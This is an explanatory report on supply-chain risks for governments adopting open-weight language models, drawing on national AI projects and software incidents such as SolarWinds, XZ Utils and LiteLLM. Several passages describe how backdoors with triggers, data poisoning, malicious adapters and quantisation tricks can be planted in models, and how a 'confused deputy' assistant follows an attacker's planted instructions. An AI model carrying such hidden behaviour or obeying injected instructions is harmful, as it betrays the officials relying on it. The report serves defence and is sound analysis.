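# Supply chain integrity of open-weight models adopted for strategic autonomy

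## What does a government take on when it adopts an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds. With many well-known AI services, the company keeps the weights private, users send requests over the internet, and the company can change the model or shut off access.

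Many governments dislike depending on that connection. They want strategic autonomy, the ability to use and change a technology without another state or company being able to cut them off or steer them. Policy debates mostly use the word "sovereignty". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean a state's capacity to make its own decisions about developing, deploying and governing AI. The fear of being cut off has some basis. The same paper reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

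Open-weight models address part of that fear, because nobody can recall every copy once a developer has published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a hazard, since the developer of a dangerous model can't take it back, but it is the main attraction for a government worried about losing access. The loss in quality is also modest. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best private ones by only several months.

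Meinhardt and colleagues caution that open-weight models reduce dependence without ending it, since running them at scale still typically requires foreign chips and cloud services. Anyone who downloads a model also relies on the people who trained, modified and distributed it, and perhaps on those who maintain it.

A hypothetical ministry wants an assistant to draft documents and write code. Its staff go to a model hub, a site from which people download models. The dominant hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models. The staff make an ordinary choice, a quantised fine-tune of a foreign base model. The base model is the general model that a large developer trained. A fine-tune is a base model trained further on a smaller set of data, here to improve its command of the ministry's language. A quantised copy stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

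### What is in the download

Most of the download is weights. For the larger model in Apertus, a Swiss family led by two universities and a supercomputing centre, the weights take up 132 gigabytes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers quantised the model to about 49 gigabytes, which lets it run on a single graphics card.

The model's weights come with several much smaller files. A configuration file specifies how to assemble the model and holds settings such as when it should stop generating text. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into input text for the model. Some models also include code that runs on the adopter's machine when the model loads.

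The small files that come with a model's weights also matter. Shortly before the release of Apertus 1.5, an outside tester found that the larger model misbehaved when using tools (other programs that a model can call on, such as a search engine). It would write a request to a tool and then generate the tool's reply itself instead of stopping to wait for it. The cause was a faulty configuration file. The error was accidental and the developers corrected it, but a saboteur could make the same edit.

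The download usually doesn't include a record of how the weights were made. A fully open model comes with its training data and training code, but most releases include neither. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open-source software, objects that without training code or intermediate checkpoints (snapshots from partway through training), auditors cannot replicate how a developer made a model. Apertus is fully open and includes the data, code and checkpoints. But Xu and colleagues concede that such models are increasingly rare and still less capable than open-weight ones, so a ministry that picks the model that writes the best drafts and code will probably be unable to inspect how it was made.

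### From training data to the ministry's server

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) compares how a model is made with how ordinary software is made. Training data corresponds roughly to a program's dependencies, the components its author took from other people. Training code corresponds to source code, the training run to the build that turns source code into a working program, and the weights to the finished product. The comparison is useful because security engineers already know where software supply chains tend to fail.

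The supply chain starts with training data. The first Apertus models learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any staff could read. Anyone who can publish a page on a part of the web that developers collect may therefore be able to plant examples that make the trained model misbehave, which is called data poisoning. Image collections look especially exposed, because many are only lists of web addresses, and the developer downloads whatever is at each one. The Apertus team checked those addresses against public lists of dangerous sites, and in the first production run the filter rejected fewer than 0.01% of downloads. Because this filter tests a site's reputation, it would not catch a poisoned image on a reputable site.

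The next stage is pretraining, the long computation that turns the data into a base model. The developer's staff control it, and so does anyone who has broken into their machines or the outside software they rely on. Staff can also interfere with training themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

Fine-tuning often happens elsewhere. The fine-tuner chooses the extra data and the training method, and can change almost any of the model's behaviour. Sometimes the product is an adapter, a small file of additional weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a malicious adapter changes what a model does without altering the base weights. People also fine-tune models that have already been fine-tuned. A model's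 lineage is the chain of models it was built from, and its provenance is a record of where it came from and how it was made.

The fine-tuner then uploads the result to the hub. After that, the account holder and the hub's staff can replace the files, and so can anyone who steals the account's access token, which works like a password for programs. Researchers have found 1,681 leaked tokens for Hugging Face, and some maintainers have access to hundreds of models. The model card, the page that describes a model, is no safeguard because the publisher writes it and can lie.

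Someone, not necessarily the fine-tuner, converts the files to another format or quantises them, and can alter the numbers in the process. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) concerns an attack in which the rounding done during quantisation introduces a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition. Quantising can also damage a model without an attacker. One four-bit scheme made part of the smaller Apertus model produce values that weren't numbers.

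A government that downloads a model risks getting the wrong file. Attackers have registered names on Hugging Face that make their models seem to come from a reputable organisation. A dishonest hub could also send a particular customer a different file from the one everyone else gets.

The ministry then needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and produces answers from them. The engine's maintainers can change how the model runs, and so can the ministry's own technicians, who choose the settings and decide what the assistant may access.

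Finally, the government takes on updates, such as new weights, a corrected chat template or a patch for the engine. Each new version passes through the same supply chain, and the people involved may have changed since the last one. In March 2026 New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries. It advises organisations to consider who owns a component, because control over it can affect performance or bias and may shift over time.

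### Five sources of trouble

A model has integrity if it is what its supplier says it is and does nothing hidden against its user. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes, can show that the ministry's copy matches the one on the hub. But, as the NCSC guidance notes, it doesn't detect changes made before publication. Digital signatures, which tie a hash to a named publisher, don't detect those changes either.

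Integrity can fail, or quietly lapse, in five ways:

- The developer plants something. This is the classic backdoor, with a trigger (a word, phrase or circumstance) that sets it off. Developers can train one in with much the same methods that they use for everything else.
- Somebody attacks an honest developer, by poisoning the data, say, or by getting into the training software. The developer then publishes a bad model in good faith.
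- Somebody tampers with the model after release, through a stolen token, a crooked conversion or a look-alike name.
- A fine-tuner is malicious or careless. Carelessness is easy to come by. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for completing the task, and its trained refusals of dangerous requests can wear away in the process. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that reuse public fine-tunes without repeating the original safety training and with incomplete information about what the supplier did.
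- Everyone neglects it. A flaw is public knowledge and people go on using the model anyway.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that 3,757 (22.1%) of the 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as unsafe by a public security database appeared in at least one open-source project. It also counts 419 downstream fine-tunes. These figures are evidence of neglect more than malice, because a flag often means only that the model's file format can run code on loading, which is a weakness but not proof of an attack.

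Only one of the five risks requires a hostile developer, so a ministry that refuses every model from a country it distrusts deals with that risk but does little about the other four.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

People write ordinary software in programming languages that other people can read. If a program copies files to an unknown server, a reviewer can find the line responsible, delete it, and rebuild the program, although review is slow and reviewers miss things.

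Model weights can't be reviewed line by line like source code. Nobody wrote them; training adjusted them all together, and a single behaviour may depend on a great many of them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call model files "opaque, and hard to inspect", and the NCSC guidance warns that malicious changes can be hard to detect before testing. The guidance describes methods for explaining a model's internals as promising but still evolving. In practice, a ministry mostly has to ask the model questions and check the answers. This covers only the questions someone thought to ask, so a backdoor with an obscure trigger will very likely go undetected.

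Having the training data would help somewhat, but the Apertus team had all the data and code for its models and still could not trace a harmless quirk to its source. The released models sometimes claim that another company made them, particularly in less common languages. The team searched the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that conveyed another provider's identity. They suspect that the models picked up the trait from machine-written text elsewhere in the data.

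### Harm without a connection abroad

A government can keep its data secret by running the model on a server with no outside connection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. Weights are numbers and can't send anything by themselves, but the code that loads them can do whatever the server permits. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) notes that Safetensors, a widely available file format, prevents code from running when the file is loaded because it holds only data.

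But most of the ways the assistant could hurt the ministry involve its answers, which staff are meant to receive. It might write a function with a subtle security hole, which a programmer accepts and puts into a public website that is connected to the internet even though the assistant is not. Or it might draft briefings that leave out an inconvenient option whenever a certain country comes up, so that a minister decides on slanted advice even though no data has crossed a border.

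An assistant that is allowed to send email, edit files or run commands poses a greater risk, because bad text can lead it to take harmful actions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the "confused deputy" the most dangerous pattern. In this pattern, an official delegates authority to the assistant, which then reads a document written by an attacker and follows instructions in it to use that authority for the attacker's ends. A model with no backdoor can fail this way too, so even proof that a model is clean would not make it safe to give it access to the ministry's email.

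### What the ministry has to find out

Before it relies on the assistant, the ministry faces three questions.

Is there a backdoor in the model? The base developer could have planted one, and so could anyone who handled the weights afterwards.

A ministry that adopts a fine-tuned model takes on the risk that someone poisoned the fine-tune. It knows the base model by reputation, but it may know the fine-tuner only as an account name, and it has probably never seen the fine-tuning data.

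When a company hosts a model, it can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. A ministry that runs its own copy has to arrange the repair itself. The base developer, the fine-tuner and whoever quantised the files may be three different parties, none of which has a contract with the ministry or necessarily knows that it exists.

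## Whose models do national AI projects build on?

Most governments that want their own model adapt one that a foreign company trained, roughly as the hypothetical ministry did. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects to build up domestic AI in its public *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). The index covers data centres and datasets as well as models, and excludes the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's authors, breaks down the model projects as they stood in January 2026.

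At that point the Index held 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, and 50 of them were language model projects. The teams behind 40 of the 50 disclose how they built their models. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and four did both. The 23 teams that used an existing model name 36 base models in total, because several used more than one.

| Base model family | Developer | Times used |
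|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI (US) | 3 |
| Other | | 1 |

American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of these bases. Whisper only turns speech into text, but leaving it out hardly changes the share.

By June 2026 the list had grown to 184 projects, about 63 of them involving models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds Llama in 14 of the 25 model projects that name a base. Llama's count was also 14 in January. Chinese models have spread a little. Only one project in the Index used Qwen before 2025, and projects in six countries now build on Chinese models.

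CNAS also counts 21 projects that train from scratch. Subtracting these and the 25 that name a base from the 63 leaves about 17 with no publicly known starting point. This figure is rough, since *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a CNAS commentary on the same data, puts the from-scratch share at about 40%, which would leave closer to 13.

### What is under the national name

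A national model can keep its name while its base changes. Singapore's SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, lists the first version as trained from scratch and the second as based on Llama 3. The Index also records Qwen among SEA-LION's bases. An official who knows only that an office runs SEA-LION therefore can't tell whether Singapore, Meta or Alibaba trained the base model.

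K2 Think, the United Arab Emirates' flagship reasoning model, builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released it in September 2025, months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American companies. The country was therefore relying on both American hardware and a Chinese model.

Taiwan's TAIDE builds on Llama, so it avoids a Chinese base model but depends on an American one. Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025, builds at least partly on Mistral's models. CNAS quotes a Polish supercomputing body on why it matters to train Polish models on domestic machines: "we safeguard digital sovereignty". The machine it refers to, Helios, is an American-made system with Nvidia chips.

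The Chinese company 01.AI gave Kazakhstan direct technical help with its national model, AlemLLM, whose base model is reportedly proprietary. Kazakhstan's dependence is deeper than Poland's because outsiders can't download the base model and compare it with AlemLLM.

According to 王 (2026), in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？*, Japan's government wants to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese models and plans to choose domestic ones for the Self-Defense Forces. Sakana AI is one of the candidate suppliers, but its first large language model, Namazu, is a fine-tune of Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The article, from a Chinese outlet that clearly enjoys pointing out this dependence, also reports that Sakana has started training its own series of models from scratch, with the smaller version due in spring 2027.

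Switzerland's Apertus and some of Spain's models do not build on a foreign model. The Index lists Spain's ALIA as a from-scratch project, but Lawfare's table lists the Spanish family as including both models trained from scratch and models based on existing ones, so the "from scratch" label has to apply to individual models. Spain's stated aim is independence, and its digital minister, Óscar López, credits the government's work with boosting "the technological independence of Spain and Europe".

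A country that trains a model from scratch usually gets a somewhat worse one than if it had built on an existing model. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in the Index have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A smaller model can still be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the resulting model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

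### Why governments want the weights at home

CNAS sorts the motives for these projects into security, economic growth, culture and autonomy, and notes that they often overlap. South Korea's programme, which combines several of these motives, aims to make the country one of the top three AI powers. In the technical report for the model it trained from scratch, SK Telecom writes of reducing "reliance on foreign proprietary models" while capturing Korean language and culture.

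According to CNAS, most countries mainly want to run, change and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company's online service or licence terms. Most don't insist on having trained it themselves. Privacy law is another reason to run models at home, and Chatham House, a British research institute, points to worries about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel US-based companies to hand over data. Those worries remain if a ministry runs its own copy of the weights on an American company's cloud.

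The fear of being cut off was borne out most clearly on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down for everyone. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. About two weeks later the department let a list of trusted partners resume using Mythos 5, and both models became available again on July 1.

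A foreign ministry that depended on either model could have done nothing about this. Its assistant would have stopped working even if the ministry had paid its bills and broken no rules.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main international reaction as concern about an American "kill switch". The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the three weeks without Fable pushed many companies to try open-weight models, which they can get through several providers or perhaps run themselves. DigitalToday reported that four days after the order, Kim Sung-hoon, the head of the Korean developer Upstage, was presenting South Korea as a neutral partner for countries that want to build AI without the Americans or the Chinese.

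Still, the order mostly confirmed an existing fear of losing access. Governments had already launched well over a hundred of the projects in the Index by January, and CNAS gives that fear as a reason more countries train from scratch.

A downloaded copy of Llama or Qwen would have kept working throughout those three weeks. But having the current weights doesn't guarantee access to the next ones. An earlier American rule briefly put model weights on the export control list, until President Trump rescinded it. China may also restrict access. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report on Chinese models that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced ones.

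### How the origin of a model gets lost

Only the files and web pages that accompany a model's weights identify the earlier models it was built from, and anyone who adapts the model can rewrite those files and pages. The committees warn in their foreword that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin.

National projects can lengthen the supply chain. According to Consensus Drift, 43 of the 50 language model projects have released weights in some form or plan to, and others can then build on them if the licence allows it. A company that fine-tunes K2 Think, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inherits whatever Alibaba put into that model. A ministry that buys the company's product may not know that it is based on either model.

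This already happens in commercial products. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base from Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises the committees' report, says the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base.

A similar dispute in Japan involved public money. In March 2026 the internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called the country's largest high-performance AI model. A programme backed by the trade ministry had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" and named no base model. Within a day, according to the technology blog KOCPC, developers had opened the configuration file and found that it contained the name of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, and that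 the number of layers and internal dimensions matched DeepSeek V3's.

Rakuten most likely started from DeepSeek's weights. The matching configuration shows only that the two models share a design, since anyone can train new weights using DeepSeek's design. But training 671 billion parameters from scratch would have been a remarkable feat, and Rakuten didn't claim to have done it. KOCPC also reports that Rakuten left out DeepSeek's licence and then added a notice file.

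South Korea has had the most thorough public argument about the origin of its AI models, because its national programme made originality a condition of funding. On January 1, 2026, the head of another AI company accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. The accuser cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation parameters, a small set of weights that keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage held a public session the next day, broadcast it live and disclosed its training records. Its chief executive argued that these parameters look alike in any two models of the usual design. The accuser apologised on January 3.

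Upstage could clear its name because it had the records of its own training run. Someone who had only downloaded Solar Open would have had a suspicious percentage but no way to tell whether the suspicion was justified.

In the programme's other dispute, which ended differently, outside developers noticed that a model from Naver Cloud contained an encoder, the component that turns images into numbers for the language model, that was almost identical to one from Qwen 2.5. Newsspace (2026) gives the similarity as 99.51%. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the science ministry said Naver had openly stated in its technical report that it used existing weights for its video and audio encoders. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small.

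The ministry disqualified Naver anyway. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) says that a team may use open-source tools but must start from newly initialised weights and train them itself. The ministry said that Naver had kept the encoder frozen, but DigitalToday's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* says that Naver had fine-tuned it.

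The Korean rule covers who did the work, not the model's integrity, so a team can satisfy it and still train on poisoned data. Naver had documented the foreign part of its model, so a careful buyer could learn more about that model's origins than they could at first learn about Composer 2's.

None of these models was obscure, but ordinary business use is harder to trace. The House committees' first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download the weights without any contract with the developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Yet both Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of use, as IANS's *US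 lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes.

Download figures aren't much better, because one download can serve a whole company and an automated test may fetch the same file every night. The committees put Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading model hub at 41% over the preceding year, but they needed document requests and briefings to learn what just three companies were running.

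### The same standard for every base

The committees investigated only Chinese models, but a Llama or Mistral base can go unnoticed in the same way. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba all withhold their full training data, so Poland can't inspect how Mistral's models were made, just as the UAE can't with Qwen.

The United States has the worse record so far on cutting off access to models. It has shut off foreign access to one, while China has reportedly considered restrictions. Chinese developers may pose the greater risk of planting something in a model. The committees' chairmen argue that these developers increasingly answer to Beijing, and a US ally could reasonably think Meta less likely than Alibaba to act against it. But trust in the developer's motives addresses only one of the five ways that integrity can fail.

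Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all have national models built on Llama, and no other base appears in as many projects. These projects may use different versions, but a flaw that ran through the family could reach all five countries. If governments were to share the cost of examining one family of weights, the Index would support starting with Llama.

Treating only Chinese bases as shameful could also make them harder to find. A critic cited by KOCPC points out that Rakuten named Mistral as the base of an earlier model but did not name DeepSeek in 2026. This is one case, and Rakuten's reasons aren't known. But developers have a reason to leave out the name of a Chinese base if they expect to lose a government contract over it and wouldn't expect to lose one over a French base.

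## What do past attacks on software supply chains teach?

Governments have relied on other people's software for decades, and SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4Shell are among the best-documented of the serious security incidents that followed. Since late 2024, attackers have also targeted the packages that developers use to build and serve AI. Investigators of these incidents could read the suspect code, but a ministry can't read a suspect model's weights in the same way.

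### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a bad build

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their internal networks. Its customers included many large companies and much of the US federal government. According to Krebs on Security (2021), attackers got into the company's development systems on September 4, 2019, and soon began testing whether they could slip code into Orion.

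The attackers tampered with the build rather than the stored source code. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped with the investigation, describes the tool the attackers installed on the build server. Every second, Sunspot checked whether the server was building Orion. If it was, Sunspot swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor (here, a hidden way into the customer's network). It put the original back when the build finished, so a developer who opened the file afterwards would have seen nothing wrong.

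The attackers took great care to avoid errors, which would have led developers to investigate. Sunspot checked the hash of the original file to make sure the replacement would be compatible, and the added code switched off compiler warnings it might have triggered.

The Hacker News (2021) reported that attackers had compromised SolarWinds' build and code-signing systems as early as October 2019. SolarWinds later signed the compromised software and shipped it as a normal update. The signature was valid, but it proved only that the update came from SolarWinds.

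The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network, about 15 months after the attackers first got into SolarWinds. SC Media reports that two earlier customer support inquiries now appear related to the attack. Most recipients of the backdoor saw no further activity, and SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred customers seem to have interested the attackers enough to receive more malware.

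At SolarWinds, the protection of the build server failed. A second build on a separate machine would have helped, because the company could have compared the two results. The comparison works only if the same source code reliably produces the same program, which many build systems don't guarantee.

### XZ Utils: half a second too slow

XZ Utils is a free file-compression package that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful work for more than two years and won the long-time maintainer's trust and, with it, the right to publish releases. In early 2024, two of those releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor.

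Freund (2024), the engineer who discovered the xz backdoor, explained how it worked in a mailing-list post, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He found most of the malicious code inside two compressed files disguised as test data. Reviewers expect such files to be unreadable. The line that unpacked them appeared only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download, so someone who read the project's public source code would not have seen it.

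Once a distributor had built the package, the hidden code could get into the SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. There it intercepted the check on login keys. It activated only on certain Linux systems and only inside the SSH server, and it checked for some debugging tools.

Freund, a database developer, wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher". He had noticed that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Freund traced the delay to the compression library and published the finding on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. Few stable Linux systems had adopted either version by then.

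A signature would not have helped against the XZ attack because, as Liguori (2024) pointed out, the attacker clearly had access to the signing key. The project's weakness was its reliance on one trusted person. Comparing the packaged release with the public source code would have revealed the extra line. Refusing unreadable files would also have helped. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) later cited XZ when it advised projects not to let contributors add such files, but a ministry can't apply that rule to model weights, which are themselves unreadable.

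### Log4Shell: a flaw that users couldn't locate

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, traces a security flaw in Log4j to July 2013. An outside contributor proposed a feature for looking up data stored elsewhere, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it. They didn't notice that the feature let text in a log message make a program fetch and run code from an attacker's server. Programs often log what users type, so an attacker might only have to type the right text into a form.

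An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the Log4j flaw privately on November 24, 2021. Apache put a fix into its public source code on December 5, but people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese platform WeChat before the official release was ready. Apache hurried the release out on December 10. Within days Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, so organisations that had just updated had to update again.

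Most organisations didn't know where they used Log4j, because it was buried inside other products. Apache had no list of users either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had to compile a public list of affected products during the emergency, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board found that the organisations that responded best already knew which of their systems used Log4j. Attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, but the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

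The 2013 review was the control that failed. The Board concluded that an experienced security reviewer could have caught the problem, but the volunteers had no money for one. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, would have saved much of the searching during the emergency.

Alibaba's part in this matters to governments that use its Qwen models. Its engineer followed accepted practice by telling the maintainers first, but the Board worried that China's disclosure laws could let Beijing learn of serious flaws before they are fixed. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba notified the responsible ministry on December 13. If that is right, Alibaba's report gave Beijing no advance notice.

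### Packages for building and serving AI

Ultralytics makes a popular Python package for image-recognition models. Developers install it from PyPI, the main public index of Python software. On December 4, 2024, a malicious version appeared there and stayed up for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). A second followed the next day and stayed up for about an hour. The attackers had tampered with a cache, a store of files that the project's automated build system reused.

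*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users noticed a mismatch between the code on PyPI and the project's public source code, and that another user saw a processor running at full capacity. Publishing records then showed investigators that the first two malicious versions had come through the project's own build system. On December 7 the attackers published two more with an old access token that the project had never revoked. These versions had no publishing record, but installation tools weren't yet checking for one.

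LiteLLM is a package that gives programs a common way to call models from many suppliers as well as models that an organisation runs itself, so a ministry might well put it in front of its own open-weight model. The first attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the compromise of Trivy to March 19, 2026. Five days later, LiteLLM's build system downloaded and ran the compromised scanner, which stole the token for publishing on PyPI. The attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

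In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blamed the attack on three weaknesses: every step of the build shared one environment, that environment contained long-lasting publishing credentials, and the scanner was not fixed to a known version. Correcting any of these might have stopped the attack.

The company FutureSearch discovered the malware because of a bug in it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious code kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. A plug-in for a code editor had installed LiteLLM automatically as one of its dependencies.

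PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI blocked the package itself. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle of the software, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

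The maintainers then rebuilt their release system and began signing their container images. But on October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen access tokens to push and approve the release. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, reports that they had pointed the pipeline at a look-alike copy of the source code, and puts the exposure at about two hours. As with SolarWinds, the supplier's own system signed the malware. A record of where the source code came from might have exposed the switch if users had checked it.

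Similar attacks hit other AI companies in 2026. In May, attackers published a malicious version of a Python package from Mistral. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's package for building AI agents and released two versions in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). These attacks targeted the software around models, not the weights.

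### Four needs

An organisation has to know what software it runs, including components it didn't choose to install. Log4Shell is the clearest example, but the FutureSearch engineer hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM either. For a model, this means knowing the base model and any fine-tunes it came from, as well as the inference engine and other software around it.

It also has to know that nobody altered the files after the supplier approved them. Hashes and signatures can show this, but they would not have caught the backdoors in Orion or XZ, because the suppliers' own releases already contained them.

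An organisation therefore needs to know which source code went into the software, which machine built it and who approved the release. For XZ, even a perfect record of these details would have led back to a trusted maintainer, so somebody would still have had to examine what that maintainer added.

Finally, an organisation has to be able to replace a component quickly. Log4j's history was public and its releases were genuine, but users still had to update millions of machines in a hurry. After the LiteLLM attack in March, affected users had to remove the package and also change every password and key that the malware might have taken.

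Replacing software quickly can conflict with caution about new versions. PyPI suggests that developers wait before installing a new release, for instance three days, so that others have time to find any malware. Such a wait would have protected them from both LiteLLM attacks. But less than two hours after the Log4j flaw became public, one company saw attackers and researchers scanning for vulnerable machines. PyPI therefore recommends letting urgent security fixes skip the wait.

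### What would count as finding a backdoor in a model?

These discoveries mostly began with a side effect, such as a slow login, a crash or high processor use. The SolarWinds attackers took the most trouble to avoid side effects and also stayed hidden the longest. Known incidents probably over-represent careless attackers, since nobody can count the attacks that remain hidden.

A backdoor in a model's weights may have no such side effects. The computer does essentially the same arithmetic whatever values the weights hold, so the model would answer at its normal speed. It wouldn't need to contact a strange server or read password files. The only symptom might be an occasional bad answer, which ordinary models also give.

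Once somebody noticed a problem in the software cases, reading the code resolved most of the doubt about whether it was deliberate. Freund published his discovery of the XZ backdoor before working out exactly what it allowed an attacker to do, but a script hidden inside a fake test file has no innocent explanation. In code, concealment can be evidence of intent. Unreadable weights are not evidence of tampering, because the weights of a model nobody has tampered with are unreadable too.

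The closest equivalent for a model would be a trigger that anyone with a copy of the weights can reproduce. An investigator would publish an input that reliably makes the model do something harmful, along with nearly identical inputs that don't. For example, a coding assistant might insert the same security hole whenever a particular agency's name appears and write sound code when the name is changed.

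Such a result wouldn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour, because training can also produce strange associations by accident. Proving intent would take more evidence, such as training examples that pair the agency's name with flawed code, or records showing who added them. Researchers might also find the part of the model responsible and show that changing it removes the behaviour, which would explain how the behaviour works but not who caused it.

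A harmful trigger that others can reproduce is reason enough for a ministry to stop using a model, even without proof of intent, but accusing the developer of sabotage requires evidence of how the behaviour got into the model. Other adopters could try the same trigger on their own copies and on models built from the same base, much as LiteLLM users searched their machines for a telltale file.

It is harder to show that a model is clean than to show that ordinary software is. After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers checked their earlier releases for signs of the malware and compared them with the source code, then published a list of safe versions. A ministry that wants to go back to an older version of its model can't make the same comparison, because the weights have no readable source code.

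## How can the files and code around the weights be compromised?

A programmer can read most of the small files that come with a model's weights, unlike the weights themselves, but these files are also easier for an attacker to exploit. Training a backdoor into a model takes data, computing power and some skill, while changing one of these files takes free tools and an account to publish from. The change can make the model or the computer running it misbehave without altering anything the model has learned.

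### Weight files that run code

The oldest such problem is in the weight files themselves. For years developers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method of storing objects on disk. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to functions chosen by the file's author. Opening the file can therefore run any code the author likes, with all the permissions of the person who opened it, before the model produces any output.

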